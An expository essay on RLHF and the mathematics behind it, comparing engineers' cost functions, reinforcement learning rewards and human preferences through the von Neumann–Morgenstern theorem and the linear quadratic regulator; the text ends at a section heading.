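# Costs, rewards and preferences: how reinforcement learning came to optimise human preferences

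## Costs, rewards and preferences, and the claim that RLHF confuses them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, today usually a large language model, on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it where they cannot write a formula for a good result but can ask people which of two results is better. OpenAI credited the method when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia have used it since. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF has become one stage of post-training, a longer process that also includes the imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

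A reinforcement learning agent tries actions, receives a number in return, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that number. The number used in RLHF draws on ideas from several fields. Control engineers minimise costs, reinforcement learning researchers maximise rewards, and economists and decision theorists study preferences. *Entangled Preferences* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) argued that these are different kinds of thing and that RLHF treats them as the same. If this is right, much of the theory behind the optimisers may not apply to a model trained on people's choices.

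### From one comparison to a trained model

On 26 February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT running GPT-4o, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in regular rhymed couplets and describes an ocean growing in the goldfish's heart. The other has looser lines and describes a three-second memory that makes every lap of the bowl feel new. Neither poem is correct in the way that an answer to "Who is the president?" can be. Suppose that an annotator, a person whom the developers pay to compare answers, picks the rhymed one.

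The click is stored as a record of the prompt, the chosen poem and the rejected poem. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early one offered eight grades, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. But the developers still reduced the grade to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. If our annotator only slightly preferred the rhymed poem, this step discards that information.

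Next the developers train a reward model on many thousands of such records from many annotators. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts the network so that the chosen answer in each record scores above the rejected one. This commonly uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person would choose one over the other. The trained network can then score any text, including text that nobody has read, but its scores are imperfect. Lambert and colleagues put the agreement between people and the reward models of the early papers at roughly 60 to 75 per cent.

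In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves further from the one they started with. No annotator takes part in this loop. If the reward model gives high scores to rhymed couplets about animals, the language model will write more of them, whether or not an annotator would enjoy reading so many.

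These terms overlap, but Lambert's example of a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F helps to separate them. A reward function gives a number after each step or response, and the learning algorithm tries to raise the expected sum of these numbers. Lambert's gives +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that maps a situation to a distribution over actions. Here it might be "heater on below 70, otherwise off"; in RLHF it is the language model. A cost is a quantity to keep low, and engineers often tie it to something physical. For the same room, an engineer could instead write a cost function, such as the squared difference between the room's temperature and 70°F plus a price for fuel.

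A tenant in the room would rather have it at 68 than at 74. This is a preference, a relation between two options that doesn't give either one a score. If she turns the dial down, that choice is evidence of her preference but not the preference itself, since she may have misread the dial. A utility function gives each temperature a number, with higher numbers for temperatures she prefers. The lecture notes *Preferences and How to Learn Them* give the exact condition: $u(x) \geq u(y)$ if and only if she finds $x$ at least as good as $y$. Such a function can exist only if her preferences are complete, meaning that she can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if $x$ is at least as good as $y$, and $y$ as $z$, then $x$ is at least as good as $z$.

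Many utility functions pass that test. If 2 for 68° and 1 for 74° represent her preference, so do 200 and 1, because any strictly increasing transformation keeps the order. Such information is ordinal, meaning that it shows which option is better. Cardinal information also shows by how much. The record of the goldfish comparison is ordinal, but the score the reward model later gives each poem appears cardinal.

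### The claim and its restatements

Lambert and colleagues call the differences between costs, rewards and preferences "ontological", meaning that they are different kinds of things. This is a stronger claim than a complaint about bad data. More accurate data would not remove a difference in kind, just as better scales would not turn a taste for heavy coats into a weight.

Their case is historical. The idea of scoring decisions goes back at least to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to consider a good or an evil together with its probability, and continues through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures and Frank Ramsey's work on belief and decision. Control theory developed methods for systems with a definite notion of success, such as minimising the energy a machine uses over a run. Reinforcement learning took much of its mathematics from control theory and its notion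 of reward from the psychology of animal learning, in which evolution has fixed what counts as rewarding. In both fields the cost or reward is a function, so the same action in the same state returns the same value. But people change their minds. An annotator who has read poems all afternoon may judge the next pair differently than she would have at nine in the morning, yet training treats her labels as independent draws from one stable source. They conclude that a reward model, at best, compresses many rewards into a single function.

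This groups costs with rewards and separates both from preferences, although the paper's abstract describes a three-way distinction. Lambert had drawn that distinction more clearly in March, in his Interconnects newsletter essay *The implicit dynamics of optimizing costs vs. rewards vs. preferences* (2023). He described cost functions as expressions that engineers choose to get a certain behaviour out of a control system, reward functions as signals from an environment or a game, and preference models as approximations to data that someone has already measured. He also gave reasons to expect preferences to drift: people come to like what they see often, they repeat what has brought them pleasure, and their happiness returns to a baseline after a change. He took these effects from work on recommender systems, so they make drift among annotators likely but are not measurements of it.

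The most useful part of *Entangled Preferences* is its distinction between assumptions, which are explicit premises stated and defended in a theoretical literature, and presumptions, which are implicit premises that people in a field accept in practice without arguing for them. The paper lists six presumptions and a smaller number of assumptions. The assumptions include that preferences and goals can be quantified and measured, and that problems of maximising reward have optimal solutions. An economist or a mathematician can say under what conditions each of these holds. The presumptions include that a reward function remains a suitable target even though people's preferences shift, and that one model can represent many users once training has pooled their comparisons. RLHF depends on something like these two presumptions in practice, but it was not built on a proof of either.

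The boundary between assumptions and presumptions is not entirely clean, as the authors admit about the aggregation of preferences. Some economists treat aggregation as a core assumption of their field and argue over its conditions, while RLHF adopts it in a looser form. So the same proposition can be an assumption in one discipline and a presumption in another. I find it easiest to read the labels as describing how a community holds a belief, not whether the belief is false.

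Lambert has since repeated the claim more sharply. *Reward is not enough*, an early Interconnects essay, had only asked whether a single number could represent how different people value different things. By 2026, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture to accompany his book, Lambert had a slogan for the claim, "Costs ≠ rewards ≠ preferences". In the lecture he traces rewards to psychology and convenience, whereas the 2023 essay had traced them to an environment. He adds that RLHF inherits the optimisers of reinforcement learning without their guarantees, and that reducing preferences to rewards is the root cause of many biases in RLHF that nobody can fully remove. The historical argument alone does not establish that last claim. A bias towards long answers, for example, might come from the reduction to one number or from annotators who like long answers.

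Few people dispute that RLHF combines ideas from different fields. The web page for Stanford University's *CS329H Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026) introduces the subject as "assembled from six fields that rarely talk". People disagree about whether it matters how well these ideas fit together.

### Is the difference only notation?

Costs and rewards may seem equivalent, because any cost function $c$ can be turned into a reward $r = -c$. The policy with the lowest expected total cost is then the policy with the highest expected total reward, and a theorem about one translates into a theorem about the other. Interconnects mentions that graduate students routinely make this conversion.

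Preferences also seem easy to express as rewards. If a person can rank a finite set of options without cycles, some function reproduces the ranking, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem gives conditions under which a function can also represent her preferences over gambles. If we treat this function as a reward, the usual algorithms apply. When preferences drift, we can add inputs such as the annotator, the time, the screen layout and what she has already read, so that the same inputs again return the same number. Disagreement between two annotators becomes a difference in one input, and reinforcement learning has long handled rewards that contain random noise. On this view, where a number comes from doesn't affect how it is optimised. The only remaining complaint is that RLHF fits a crude model to noisy data, which its practitioners would readily accept.

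Much of this is right. The sign flip in particular is sound, provided that one carries it through. (Signs do go astray. *Entangled Preferences* prints the reward model's training loss as $\log(1 + e^{r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}})$, with the two scores the wrong way round, and a program that minimised the formula as printed would learn to score the rejected poem above the chosen one.)

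Negating a cost function gives exactly one reward function, but many reward functions fit the same set of preferences, and maximising them can lead to different behaviour. Suppose an annotator ranks three poems, A over B over C. Scores of 10, 8 and 0 fit her ranking, and so do 10, 2 and 0. A policy that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 5 on either set of scores. That is worse than always writing B on the first set, which averages 8, but better on the second, where B averages 2. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so its result depends on the spacing between scores, which her ranking does not specify.

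A model that could always write A would never face this choice. But training constantly involves similar choices, because one set of parameters has to serve thousands of prompts, and a change that improves the poems may make the recipes worse. Perhaps the spacing can come from elsewhere, such as how often annotators disagree, but that would need an argument about what disagreement measures, which changing the notation does not provide.

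The proposal to add more inputs has a similar gap. A function with those inputs may well exist, but an ordinary reward model receives only the prompt and the answer. Interconnects compares this to learning from an environment with several reward functions and no labels showing which is active. So the objection succeeds against anyone who thinks the words "cost", "reward" and "preference" are enough to establish a difference. It leaves open whether treating one kind of number as another changes what a trained system does, or what anyone can prove about it.

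### Three questions to ask of each number

That has to be settled case by case, by asking who supplies the number, how it can be changed without changing its meaning, and what optimising it guarantees.

The distinction between costs from engineers, rewards from environments and preferences from people is less clear once we ask who supplies the number. In the thermostat example, a programmer wrote the +1 reward, just as an engineer would have written the cost, and Interconnects concedes that rewards do not always come from the environment. By convention, as Lambert notes, the designer of a standard reinforcement learning agent treats the reward as a static part of the environment and leaves it alone. Developers who use RLHF are not restrained in this way, since they hire the annotators, write their instructions, and can retrain the reward model if they dislike the results. The reward model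 may also have preferences from the network it started as. One of the six presumptions in *Entangled Preferences* is that its preferences come only from the comparisons the developers collected, which looks doubtful for a network that began as a language model trained on a large part of the web.

Temperature is an everyday example of which changes to a scale are permissible. Celsius and Fahrenheit each have an arbitrary zero, so a day at 20°C is not twice as warm as a day at 10°C. In Fahrenheit, the same days are 68 and 50 degrees. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both scales. The step from 10°C to 20°C is twice the step from 10°C to 15°C, and in Fahrenheit the steps are 18 and 9 degrees. To convert one scale to the other, we multiply by a positive constant and add another constant, which is a positive affine transformation. Any statement about temperature that remains true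 after such a transformation is safe to make. Measurement theorists call this kind of scale an interval scale.

Length has a true zero, so we can change its numbers in fewer ways. If we convert metres to centimetres, a two-metre plank is still twice as long as a one-metre plank, but if we add 32 to both lengths, that ratio is lost. Length is therefore measured on a ratio scale. The finishing order of a race is an ordinal scale, which allows far more changes. First, second and third could become 1, 5 and 90 without any loss, because the order never showed whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute. Averages of ordinal numbers therefore have no particular meaning.

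Subtracting a constant from every reward can change which policy is best. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, the reward is +1 for every step until the pole falls and the episode ends. If we subtract 2 from every step's reward, each step yields −1, so the best policy is to drop the pole at once. The same subtraction does no harm in ordinary RLHF, where each answer gets one score and every policy's average falls by the same amount. A rule about permissible changes can therefore hold for one kind of reward and fail for another, even though both are called "reward".

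With a fixed formula in a well-understood system, an engineer can sometimes find the best policy and prove that it is best. Lambert and colleagues write that most cost and reward functions can return an explicit optimal behaviour and that models of human preference never can. This seems too strong, because a reward model stays fixed during a typical training run, and in any finite set of answers at least one has the top score. But a top score doesn't guarantee that people would prefer that answer.

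An algorithm may fail to reach a target even when the target is correct. The squared cost is lower at 51°F than at 50°F, so the thermostat can learn that warming is an improvement, but Lambert's +1 reward is zero at both temperatures and gives it nothing to learn from. In the CartPole example from Interconnects, balancing a pole that starts upright is easy to learn because every step brings a reward, while swinging it up from below is hard because the reward arrives only near the top.

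With a learned reward, the greater danger is optimising too well. In Interconnects' *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, Lambert reported a talk that John Schulman of OpenAI gave at a machine learning conference in 2023. Schulman treated the reward model's score as a proxy for what people want, and described over-optimisation as the point at which raising the score further stops improving the true objective and begins to damage it. Lambert was frustrated that the public measurements of this effect used a second, "gold" reward model in place of people. They show how one fitted function diverges from another, so any conclusion about people's actual preferences is still an inference.

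## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem: from preferences to utility

Ranking A over B over C does not show whether B is nearly as good as A or hardly better than C. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way to measure these gaps, using a person's preferences among gambles on A, B and C as well as among the options themselves. If these preferences meet four conditions, a utility function represents them, and the preferences determine the relative sizes of the gaps between its values. The idea of judging wants by gambles was nearly three centuries old by then, and much of its history is a dispute about where the numbers come from.

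### From fair bets to utility

In the *Port-Royal Logic* (1662), Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole complained that people look at the size of a prize or a danger and forget how likely it is. They recommended calculating with both, as in a game where ten players stake a crown each and one wins all the stakes. Each player could gain nine crowns or lose one, but is nine times likelier to lose, so the prospects of gain and loss balance and the game is fair. A lottery whose organiser keeps a tenth of the money is unfair. The Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens had stated the general rule five years earlier. In an example Moscati gives in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, Huygens valued an even chance of three or seven shillings at five shillings, the average payoff.

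Daniel Bernoulli rejected this rule in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (published in Latin in 1738 and in English in 1954). Suppose a very poor man holds a ticket that will pay 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. The average payoff is 10,000. Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell the ticket for 9,000, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. Both can be right if a ducat matters more to the poor man. Bernoulli therefore supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. For wealth $x$ this gives $dy = b\,dx/x$, so $y = b\log(x/a)$, where $a$ is the person's starting wealth and $b$ is a constant. He then valued a gamble by its average utility.

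Bernoulli applied his formula to insurance. Caius, a merchant in St Petersburg, is waiting for a cargo from Amsterdam that will sell for 10,000 rubles. Five ships in a hundred sink on that route, so his average loss is 500 rubles, and the cheapest insurance costs 800. A merchant who considered only the average payoff would not buy it. By Bernoulli's formula, Caius should insure if he owns less than about 5,043 rubles apart from the cargo, and an insurer worth more than about 14,243 rubles gains by selling him the policy.

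Bernoulli also applied the formula to a puzzle from his cousin Nicolas. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds half a ducat to the average payoff, which is therefore infinite, yet no reasonable person would pay even twenty ducats to play. By the formula, the game is worth two ducats to a man who owns nothing, about four to a man with a hundred, and about six to a man with a thousand.

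The constant $b$ drops out of all these calculations, so the unit of Bernoulli's utility was arbitrary. The shape of the curve does affect the results, but he had no way to check it. He had not derived it from anyone's choices, and neither had Gabriel Cramer, another Swiss mathematician, who in 1728 used a square root instead of the logarithm and arrived at a price of about 2.9 ducats for the coin game.

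### The retreat to rankings, and Ramsey's way out

Jeremy Bentham extended the calculation from money to pleasures and pains of every kind, which made the measurement harder still. Economists took up Bernoulli's theory in the 1870s and, according to Moscati, most of them accepted it with some reservations until the 1910s. But Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist, had meanwhile argued that the theory of demand needs only the order of a consumer's preferences, because any increasing transformation of her utility predicts the same purchases. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from the purchases themselves. A shopper who buys one basket when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first, and she contradicts herself if she later buys the second when she could afford either. (Amartya Sen would later question the step from choice to preference.)

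This was a problem for expected utility because an average depends on the spacing between numbers, and the ordinalists had concluded that the spacing between utilities was meaningless. By the early 1940s few economists defended Bernoulli's theory.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had by then described how to infer the spacing between utilities from choices. His essay *Truth and Probability* was published in 1931, after his death. Suppose a person thinks a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails and doesn't care about the result for its own sake. She is indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and "B on heads, C on tails". Moving from the second bet to the first improves her result on heads from B to A and worsens it on tails from C to D. Since she is indifferent, these changes must cancel out, so the gap in utility between A and B equals the gap between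 C and D. With enough such comparisons, Ramsey could build a utility scale, which he then used to measure how strongly she believes other things.

Lambert and colleagues call Ramsey's essay "the first quantitative application" of the ideas that began with the *Port-Royal Logic*, and Lambert repeats the sentence in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his online book. On any ordinary reading this is wrong, because Bernoulli had priced marine insurance nearly two hundred years earlier, and Arnauld and Nicole had worked through odds of nine to one. Ramsey was early in deriving both utilities and probabilities from a person's preferences among bets, where Bernoulli had assumed a utility curve. That contribution is narrower, but it matters more for RLHF.

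### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern simplified the problem by taking the probabilities as known. Their book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, appeared in 1944, and they added the proof in an appendix to the second edition in 1947.

A lottery is a gamble with known probabilities. The lottery $pA + (1-p)C$ gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. A certain outcome is a lottery with only one possible result, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ can themselves be lotteries. $A \succsim B$ means that the person finds $A$ at least as good as $B$, and $A \sim B$ means that she is indifferent between them. The statement of the axioms here follows *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023).

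Completeness and transitivity, the two conditions for a ranking, must now hold for all lotteries $A$, $B$ and $C$. Completeness means that $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$ (or both), and transitivity means that if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.

Independence is the condition that, for all $A$, $B$, $C$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$A \succsim B \iff pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C.$$

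Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. Both pay chocolate on tails, but on heads the first pays an apple and the second a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads, because the coins differ only in what they pay on heads.

Continuity is the condition that, if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, there is some $p$ between 0 and 1 for which

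$$pA + (1-p)C \sim B.$$

In other words, there is always some probability at which she is indifferent between the gamble on the best and worst options and the certainty of the middle one. This rules out anything infinitely good or bad. Arnauld and Nicole would have rejected this assumption, because they ended their book by arguing that the smallest chance of salvation is worth more than all the happiness of this world. Someone who agrees with them would prefer any chance of salvation above zero to a certain worldly pleasure, so no probability would make her indifferent.

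Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study an outcome so unsafe that any chance of it outweighs every other consideration. They draw on Melvin Hausner's 1954 proof that without continuity, a person's preferences can still be represented numerically, but each outcome may need a list of numbers instead of a single number. We compare two lists by their first entries, and look at the second entries only if the first are equal, as in a dictionary.

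### The theorem, worked through

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ such that, for all lotteries,

$$A \succsim B \iff u(A) \geq u(B), \qquad u(pA + (1-p)C) = p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(C).$$

The first part is the ordinary definition of a utility function. The second adds that the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its results, weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that only functions of the form $au + b$, for any $a > 0$ and any $b$, satisfy both parts for the same preferences.

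Suppose a woman can win a concert ticket (A), a book (B) or a mug (C), and prefers them in that order. We ask what chance of the ticket, with the mug as the alternative, would be exactly as good to her as the book for certain. She settles on 70 per cent. We can choose any two numbers for the top and bottom of the scale, so let $u(A) = 1$ and $u(C) = 0$. Then

$$u(B) = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7.$$

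Replacing $u$ with $10u + 5$ gives the ticket, book and mug utilities of 15, 12 and 5. The gamble's expected utility is then $0.7 \times 15 + 0.3 \times 5 = 12$, the same as the book's. The zero and the unit have changed, as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the book still lies seven tenths of the way from the mug to the ticket.

Squaring $u$, by contrast, keeps the prizes in the right order, with scores of 1, 0.49 and 0, but misrepresents the woman's attitude to gambles. The gamble still averages 0.7, so a person who maximised the average squared score would take it over the book, whereas she is indifferent. If the chance of the ticket is 60 per cent, she prefers the book, since 0.7 is more than 0.6, but the squared scores favour the gamble by 0.6 to 0.49. An ordinalist would consider $u$ and $u^2$ equally good, but her attitude to gambles is evidence for $u$ over $u^2$.

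The proof for a finite set of prizes follows the same steps. Continuity supplies a break-even probability for each prize, measured against the best and the worst, and we take that probability as the prize's utility. Suppose a lottery gives her the book or the mug with equal chances. Independence lets us replace the book with the 70–30 gamble that she finds equally good. The lottery then becomes a 35 per cent chance of the ticket and a 65 per cent chance of the mug, and 0.35 is the average of the two prizes' utilities, 0.7 and 0. Any lottery reduces in this way to a gamble between the best and worst prizes, with the chance of the best equal to the lottery's average utility. Independence also implies that she prefers a higher chance of the best prize, so it follows from the axioms, without further assumption, that she ranks lotteries by average utility.

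The theorem applies to whole outcomes. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, about preferences over time, to split the utility of a long sequence of events into a reward for each step.

### What the numbers summarise

HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* describes Bernoulli's hypothesis and this one as formally identical but differently interpreted. Bernoulli started with a claim about how much good a ducat does and derived from it which gambles a sensible man would accept. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead took a person's preferences among gambles as given and derived utility numbers that summarise them.

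The utility $u(B) = 0.7$ records our reader's preferences between gambles, and doesn't mean that the book gives her seven tenths of the pleasure of the concert. She might expect to enjoy the book half as much but dislike taking chances, and the 0.7 would combine these two facts without separating them. We give the book a higher utility than a 60 per cent gamble because she prefers it, not the other way round. Carlo Zappia, a historian of economics, credits a 1948 article by Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage with making it plain to other economists that people who obey the axioms act as if they were maximising a utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's wording is less careful on the first page of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, where they describe economics as seeking an exact account of the individual's endeavour to obtain the most utility, which makes utility sound like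 something people pursue. Moscati reports that economists and philosophers still disagree about whether the numbers correspond to anything in the mind, though the mathematics doesn't depend on the answer.

The order of the argument also matters for scores fitted to data. A neural network with one output will return a number for any text, whether or not anybody's preferences meet the four axioms. That number is a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense only if its averages rank lotteries as some person ranks them. If they do, maximising the average picks the lottery that this person most prefers, but the theorem does not guarantee that this lottery is good for her.

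The guarantee also applies to only one person at a time. Each person's utility scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, so adding two people's utilities requires a further assumption, of the kind John Harsanyi later defended. Nicolas Bernoulli had seen a related difficulty by 1732, when he told his cousin that the new rule was satisfactory for a man weighing his own prospects, but that the case was different for a judge who had to value those prospects fairly.

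### Allais's gambles

Maurice Allais, a French economist, published the best-known objection in 1953. In a common version of his example, a hundred numbered tickets go into a drum and one comes out. A person first chooses between gambles 1 and 2, then, separately, between gambles 3 and 4.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
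| Gamble 2 | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| Gamble 3 | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and gamble 4 in the second. Each choice seems sensible, but no utility function allows both. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 means that

$$u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.89\,u(1) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

with prizes in millions. Taking $0.89\,u(1)$ from both sides leaves $0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$. Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 gives the same inequality the other way round. The fault lies with independence. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble the person takes, so by that axiom she should ignore them, and once we cover the last column the two choices are identical.

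Savage at first made the popular choices too. He then set out the gambles by ticket, much as in the table, and decided that his preference for gamble 4 had been a mistake. On this view, the axioms are a standard for careful decisions, and Allais found an error that people make, much as they make errors in arithmetic. But Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory*, writes that people's "reasoned judgments" often violate the assumptions of expected utility, so not every violation is a careless mistake.

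Other defenders redescribe the outcomes. A person who turns down a certain million and then draws ticket 1 gets nothing and also knows that she could have had the million. If "nothing with regret" is a different outcome from "nothing", her choices break no axiom. This is plausible for Allais's case, but if we may split an outcome whenever someone's choices look inconsistent, hardly any behaviour could count against the theory.

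A third group of theorists changed the theory. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people weight outcomes by something other than their probabilities, so a one per cent chance of ruin can get a weight of more than one per cent. Prospect theory easily accounts for the popular choices. According to Moscati, though, no rival has yet won as much agreement as expected utility once had, and philosophers have mostly kept expected utility as an account of how people ought to choose.

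How much Allais's objection matters therefore depends on what the theory is used for. Savage's reply works well for someone who wants a rule for her own decisions, but it helps much less when fitting a utility function to people's actual choices, because most people have not worked through the table and changed their minds.

### Options a person cannot compare

Completeness has attracted less attention than independence, but it is arguably the least realistic of the four axioms for ordinary judgements of quality. It requires a person either to prefer one of two options or to be indifferent between them, so it rules out having no view, which Bowling and colleagues point out is different from indifference.

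A small improvement can show whether someone is indifferent between two options or unable to compare them. Suppose an editor can't say whether a sad poem is better or worse than a funny one. If she were indifferent, fixing one clumsy word in the sad poem should make her prefer it to the funny one. Often she prefers the corrected sad poem to the original but still can't rank either against the funny one. A function that gave each poem one number could not represent this, because unranked poems would need equal scores, and two poems with different scores cannot both equal a third. In 1962 Robert Aumann published a utility theory without completeness, in which the function respects every preference a person has but also orders pairs she has not ranked.

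RLHF annotators often have to choose between responses, as they did in Anthropic's early interface. An annotator with no preference then leaves the same record as one with a slight preference, so the preferences look complete because the form required a choice.

### Comparisons without lotteries

Lambert and colleagues write that in theory the theorem gives designers "license" to construct reward functions from preferences, but they also list reasons for doubt. People's preferences may not be transitive, and the way a screen displays the options can influence which one they prefer. Even an annotator with stable, complete and transitive preferences would not supply the data the theorem uses.

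She compares one finished answer with another. If she ranks A over B over C, continuity implies that some break-even probability exists, but her ranking fits any value between 0 and 1. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help. A fourth answer that falls between A and B brings an unknown number of its own, and a perfect ranking of a million answers would still leave every gap free to stretch or shrink. Bowling and colleagues show what is missing. The statement that A beats B by as much as C beats D, $u(A) - u(B) = u(C) - u(D)$, is equivalent to

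$$\tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}D \sim \tfrac{1}{2}B + \tfrac{1}{2}C,$$

which is Ramsey's coin toss again. A claim about the size of a preference is a claim about lotteries, so data without lotteries cannot settle it. Asking annotators to grade how strongly they prefer an answer yields something that looks like size, but somebody would still have to show that "strongly" matches the odds they would accept.

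Lotteries come in later, when the developers train the language model. The model samples its answers, so for any prompt a policy is a lottery over answers, and reinforcement learning ranks policies by their average score. Suppose a user asks about the dose of a medicine. Answer A gives the correct dose, B tells the user to ask a pharmacist, and C gives a dangerous dose. Nearly everyone would rank them in that order. A cautious annotator might also want a 99.9 per cent chance of A before she would give up B and risk C, which puts B at 0.999 on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1. A reward model that scored B at 0.5 on the same scale would rank every pair as she does. On its scores, however, a policy that gives the correct dose nine times in ten and the dangerous one otherwise averages 0.9, and beats a policy that always refers the user to a pharmacist, even though she would prefer the referral.

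## The linear quadratic regulator: costs chosen by engineers

A control engineer writes the whole cost function, so she specifies how much better one outcome is than another, which an annotator who only ranks answers does not. In the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem, she can also calculate exactly which behaviour minimises that function. But engineers have often chosen the function itself by trying several and keeping the one whose results they liked.

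### Error and effort

A regulator holds a system near a target, as an autopilot holds an aircraft at a set altitude. The system's state is a list of numbers, such as positions and velocities, which together with the future inputs determine what the system will do. In the linear case a state $x_t$ is followed by $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$, where $u_t$ is the control input and $A$ and $B$ are known matrices. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, write the cost of a run as

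$$\sum_{t \geq 0} \left(x_t^\top Q\,x_t + u_t^\top R\,u_t\right),$$

with the target at zero. The first term grows with the square of the error and the second with the square of the effort, so an error of two costs four times as much as an error of one. The designer chooses the weights in $Q$ and $R$, which set how much effort a given reduction in error is worth.

Rudolf Kalman, an engineer and mathematician, published the standard solution in 1960. He traced the problem back to Wiener and Hall in about 1943. According to *Kalman on dynamics and control* (Bernhard and Deschamps, 2017), earlier solutions relied on a system's response to different frequencies and did not easily lead to efficient algorithms, especially for systems with several inputs and outputs. Kalman worked with the state directly and reduced the problem to a matrix equation, the Riccati equation, which a digital computer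 could solve. Engineers on the Apollo lunar landing programme adopted the method almost at once.

### A trolley on a rail

Suppose a trolley is $x$ centimetres from its mark, and at each step a motor moves it by $u$, so that $x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)$. Each step costs $qx^2 + ru^2$. We look for a rule of the form $u = -kx$, where $k$ is the share of the distance that the motor removes at each step. With $k = 1$ the trolley reaches the mark in one step, and with $k = 0.5$ it halves its distance each time. If $k$ is between 1 and 2, the trolley overshoots but still settles, and if $k$ is 2 or more, it never settles.

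Let $px^2$ be the lowest possible total cost from position $x$ onwards. The best move now minimises the cost of this step plus the lowest cost from the next position:

$$qx^2 + ru^2 + p(x+u)^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $u = -\frac{p}{p+r}x$, so $k = p/(p+r)$. If we put this move back into the expression, the total must again equal $px^2$, which gives the Riccati equation for the trolley:

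$$p = q + \frac{pr}{p+r}.$$

With $q = r = 1$ this becomes $p^2 - p - 1 = 0$. The positive solution is $p = 1.618$, so $k = 0.618$. A trolley that starts 10 cm from the mark moves to 3.8 cm, then 1.5, then 0.6, at a total cost of 161.8. Jumping straight there would cost 200, half of it for the initial error and half for the effort. Halving the distance at every step would cost 166.7.

Other weights give other rules:

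| Error weight $q$ | Effort weight $r$ | Best $k$ | Distance after one step | Distance after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 3.8 cm | 0.56 cm |
| 10 | 10 | 0.618 | 3.8 cm | 0.56 cm |
| 10 | 1 | 0.916 | 0.84 cm | 0.006 cm |
| 1 | 10 | 0.270 | 7.3 cm | 3.9 cm |

Multiplying both weights by ten makes the cost of every possible run ten times as large, so the best rule stays the same. Changing the ratio between the weights changes the best rule, because it changes how heavily effort is penalised relative to error.

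The best rule also keeps the system stable. As Vernade and colleagues explain, the remaining cost falls at each step by exactly what that step costs. For the trolley with equal weights of 1, the remaining cost falls from 161.8 to 23.6 in the first step, a drop of 138.2, which is the cost of that step. Every step that starts away from the mark costs something, so the remaining cost keeps falling and the trolley must approach the mark. This holds for any positive weights $q$ and $r$, so an engineer can try different values without making the trolley run away, provided that her model of it is right. If the real motor were four times as strong as she assumed, the rule with $k = 0.618$ would move a trolley from 10 cm left of the mark to nearly 15 cm right of it.

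### Minimising and maximising

Reversing the sign of the trolley's cost gives a reward of $-x^2 - u^2$, and maximising the total reward again gives $k = 0.618$. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, matches the terms of reinforcement learning to those of control: an agent is a controller, an environment is a system, the reward of a stage is the opposite of its cost, and maximising the value function is minimising the cost function.

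The fields differ in where they usually put the zero. Vernade and colleagues note that the aim in control is most often to reach a state with zero cost, and that engineers often assume costs are positive everywhere else. A trolley at rest on its mark has zero cost, so a run that settles there can have a finite total even if it never ends. The unit of cost is arbitrary, but adding 1 to the cost of every step would give every rule an infinite total over an endless run, and the totals would no longer show which rule is better.

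### Who sets the weights

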